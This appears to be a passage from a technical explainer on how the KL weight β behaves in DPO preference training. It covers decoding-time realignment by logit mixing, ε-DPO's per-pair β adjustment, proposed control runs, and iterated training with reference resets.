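The judgements beat random values on all three models but did not beat a constant β. Some single-judge versions did beat it, by 0.10 points on Qwen and 1.07 on Gemma, but He and colleagues selected those versions by their AlpacaEval 2 scores. On a fourth model, Mistral-7B, the best version scored 1.34 points below the constant β.

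The random schedule is a useful control because it separates the effect of the judgements from the effect of varying β, but its average β is about 0.165, and the judged schedule may have a different average. Shuffling the judged values among the pairs would remove that difference. The only constant values tested were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, although the earlier sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan on UltraFeedback found the best β between 0.01 and 0.02. Testing a wider range might have put the constant β further ahead.

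### Changing the strength of a finished model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to approximate a different KL weight without retraining. The optimal policy at β is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Dividing β by a positive number λ′ multiplies the exponent by λ′:

π_(β/λ′) ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)^λ′

For a given prompt, exp(r/β) is proportional to π_β/π_ref. Substituting this removes the reward:

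π_(β/λ′) ∝ π_β^λ′ · π_ref^(1−λ′)

The new policy is a mixture of two existing models, the reference and the trained model. Its log-ratio margin on every pair is λ′ times the trained model's. Setting λ′ = 0 gives the reference, λ′ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ′ = 2 gives the optimum for β/2.

The result so far is exact, but sampling from the mixture would require a sum over all possible responses. Liu, Guo and colleagues instead mix the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, as λ′ times the policy's plus (1 − λ′) times the reference's, and normalize over the next token alone. This is an approximation because it leaves out how the mixture changes the rest of the response.

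For example, suppose the first token is A or B, and the reference and the trained policy both give each a probability of 50%. After B, the response ends. After A, a second token is x or y, which the reference gives 50% each and the trained policy gives 90% and 10%. For λ′ = 2, the exact mixture starts with A 62% of the time, because it makes the response Ax much more likely. The token-level version leaves A at 50%, because both models give the first token the same probabilities.

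The approximation can work well in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarization model by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 and compared mixtures with models retrained at KL weights from 0.2 down to 0.01. The mixtures and retrained models generally had similar win rates. They differed more as λ′ rose above 1 in how often they gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. With DPO, the mixed and retrained models' win rates were correlated, and mixing correctly pointed to a larger KL weight. Liu, Guo and colleagues also used mixing to choose β = 0.2 for Zephyr, a DPO model trained at 0.1. The retrained model scored 7.23 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, close to the original's 7.37. Mixing requires running both models for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory, so they suggest using it to choose a β for retraining.

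That use assumes the trained model is near its optimum. The table compares λ′ = 2 with retraining at β/2, using exact mixing and the limiting cases from earlier. The starting margins are invented.

| Run at β = 0.1 | Δ | Δ after mixing with λ′ = 2 | Δ after retraining at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged, 73% agreement | 10 nats | 20 nats | 20 nats |
| Step-limited, Adam | 3 nats | 6 nats | About 3 nats |
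| Step-limited, plain SGD | 3 nats | 6 nats | About 1.5 nats |

In a step-limited run, mixing still doubles the margin, but retraining for the same number of steps doesn't. The mixture is still the optimum for the checkpoint's own implicit reward at half the KL weight, but it doesn't predict what another training run would produce. Fitting β′ on held-out pairs, as described earlier, and dividing it by λ′ gives the mixture's KL weight in units set by the labels.

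### Using the mixture to adjust beta during training

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this mixture during training. They write DPO's predicted preference as σ(β(z − γ)), where z is the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses and γ is the reference's, so z − γ is Δ. They describe β here as the inverse temperature of a binary classifier.

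For each pair, ε-DPO estimates what z would be at two nearby values of β, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), by mixing the two models' logits with λ′ = 1 + ε and 1 − ε. If z rises steadily as β falls, the pair uses the smaller β for this step. If z rises steadily as β grows, it uses the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average of the pairs' β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. The test needs no extra passes through either model, since DPO already computes both sets of logits.

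With exact mixing, z would equal γ + λ′Δ, and the test would simply check whether Δ is positive. Token-level mixing adds another term. Differentiating the formula at λ′ = 1 gives

dz/dλ′ = Δ − (K_w − K_l)

K_w is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the preferred response, and K_l is the same sum for the rejected one. For small ε, β therefore falls when Δ exceeds K_w − K_l and rises when Δ is smaller. Each sum grows with the length of its response, so a long preferred response makes an increase in β more likely. Two examples in the paper are consistent with this: β rises for a pair with a margin of 30.4, whose preferred response is much longer than the rejected one, and falls for a pair with a margin of −12.0, whose rejected response is longer.

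Lee and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of ε-DPO to stronger training on confusing examples, because they find that pairs whose β rises have smaller implicit reward margins on average. β-DPO does the opposite, raising β when margins are large.

Small changes to β can also add up over training. Suppose ε is 0.01, and at each step 60% of pairs get the smaller β and 40% the larger. The starting β then falls by about 0.2% per step. After 470 steps, roughly one epoch of UltraFeedback at the paper's batch size of 128, it has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.004. An ε-DPO run may therefore differ from DPO in its overall β as well as in how β varies between pairs.

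On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate over DPO from 26.8% to 35.6% for a Mistral model and from 40.3% to 46.4% for a Llama 3 model. Lee and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three values of ε for ε-DPO, but took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper. Part of the gain could come from this tuning.

Their second experiment gives better evidence about the KL penalty. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH-RLHF at four starting values of β and plotted win rate against KL divergence. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. The plot accounts for distance from the reference, but all runs used the same learning rate, so a difference in step size could still explain the result. A direct control would be to record the batch-average β at every step of an ε-DPO run, then use that value for all pairs at the same step of an ordinary DPO run. If this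 did as well, adjusting β for each pair would be unnecessary.

The test also treats the current policy as the optimum for the current β, which is least accurate early in training. Lee and colleagues found that larger values of ε tended to give lower scores at the start, and they suspect this inaccuracy was why.

### Control runs for a varying beta

β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust β in opposite directions, and both report gains over DPO on a Llama 3 model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the rule each paper proposes. The following controls would help to identify it, provided that each has its own tuned learning rate and that the comparison is made at equal KL divergence.

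| Control run | What a result as good as the adaptive method's would suggest |
|---|---|
| One constant β, equal to the adaptive run's average | The overall value of β was enough |
| The same β values, shuffled among pairs or batches | Which pairs received which β did not matter |
| A constant β in the sigmoid, with each pair's loss multiplied by β_i/β | Reweighting the pairs was enough |
| β_i in the sigmoid, with each pair's loss divided by β_i | The margin at which each pair's gradient fades was enough |

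β_i enters the gradient both as a multiplier, which sets each pair's initial weight, and inside the sigmoid. The third control varies only the multiplier and uses the same sigmoid for all pairs, while the fourth keeps their different sigmoids but starts all pairs with equal weight.

### Repeating training with a new reference

β can also change its meaning while its value stays fixed. Some teams run DPO in rounds, using the model from one round as the reference for the next. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum, the first two rounds give

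π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

After K rounds the exponent is Kr/β, so the policy is the one that a single round at β/K would have produced from the original reference. If the rounds use different values, their reciprocals add: 1/β_total = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + …

Three rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.033, just as three rounds at 0.3 are equivalent to one at 0.1. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, each round at β = 0.1 adds 10 nats to the margin, for a total of 30. The logged implicit reward margin is 1 at the end of every round, because it is computed relative to the latest reference. To measure the total movement, a team has to keep the original reference and compute the KL divergence from it.

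Real training rounds may not follow this rule. If the number of steps limits a round, the learning rate and schedule determine how far the policy moves. The sum also doesn't hold if the reward changes between rounds.

TR-DPO resets the reference during a single run. Lee and colleagues, who compare it with their own method, ε-DPO, reset the reference every 128 steps, either replacing it with the current policy or blending the two models' weights. If every interval reached its optimum, five intervals with full replacement at β = 0.1 would give the policy for β = 0.02. They found that TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO did, as the rule predicts. TR-DPO also had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence, which a smaller effective β alone doesn't explain.
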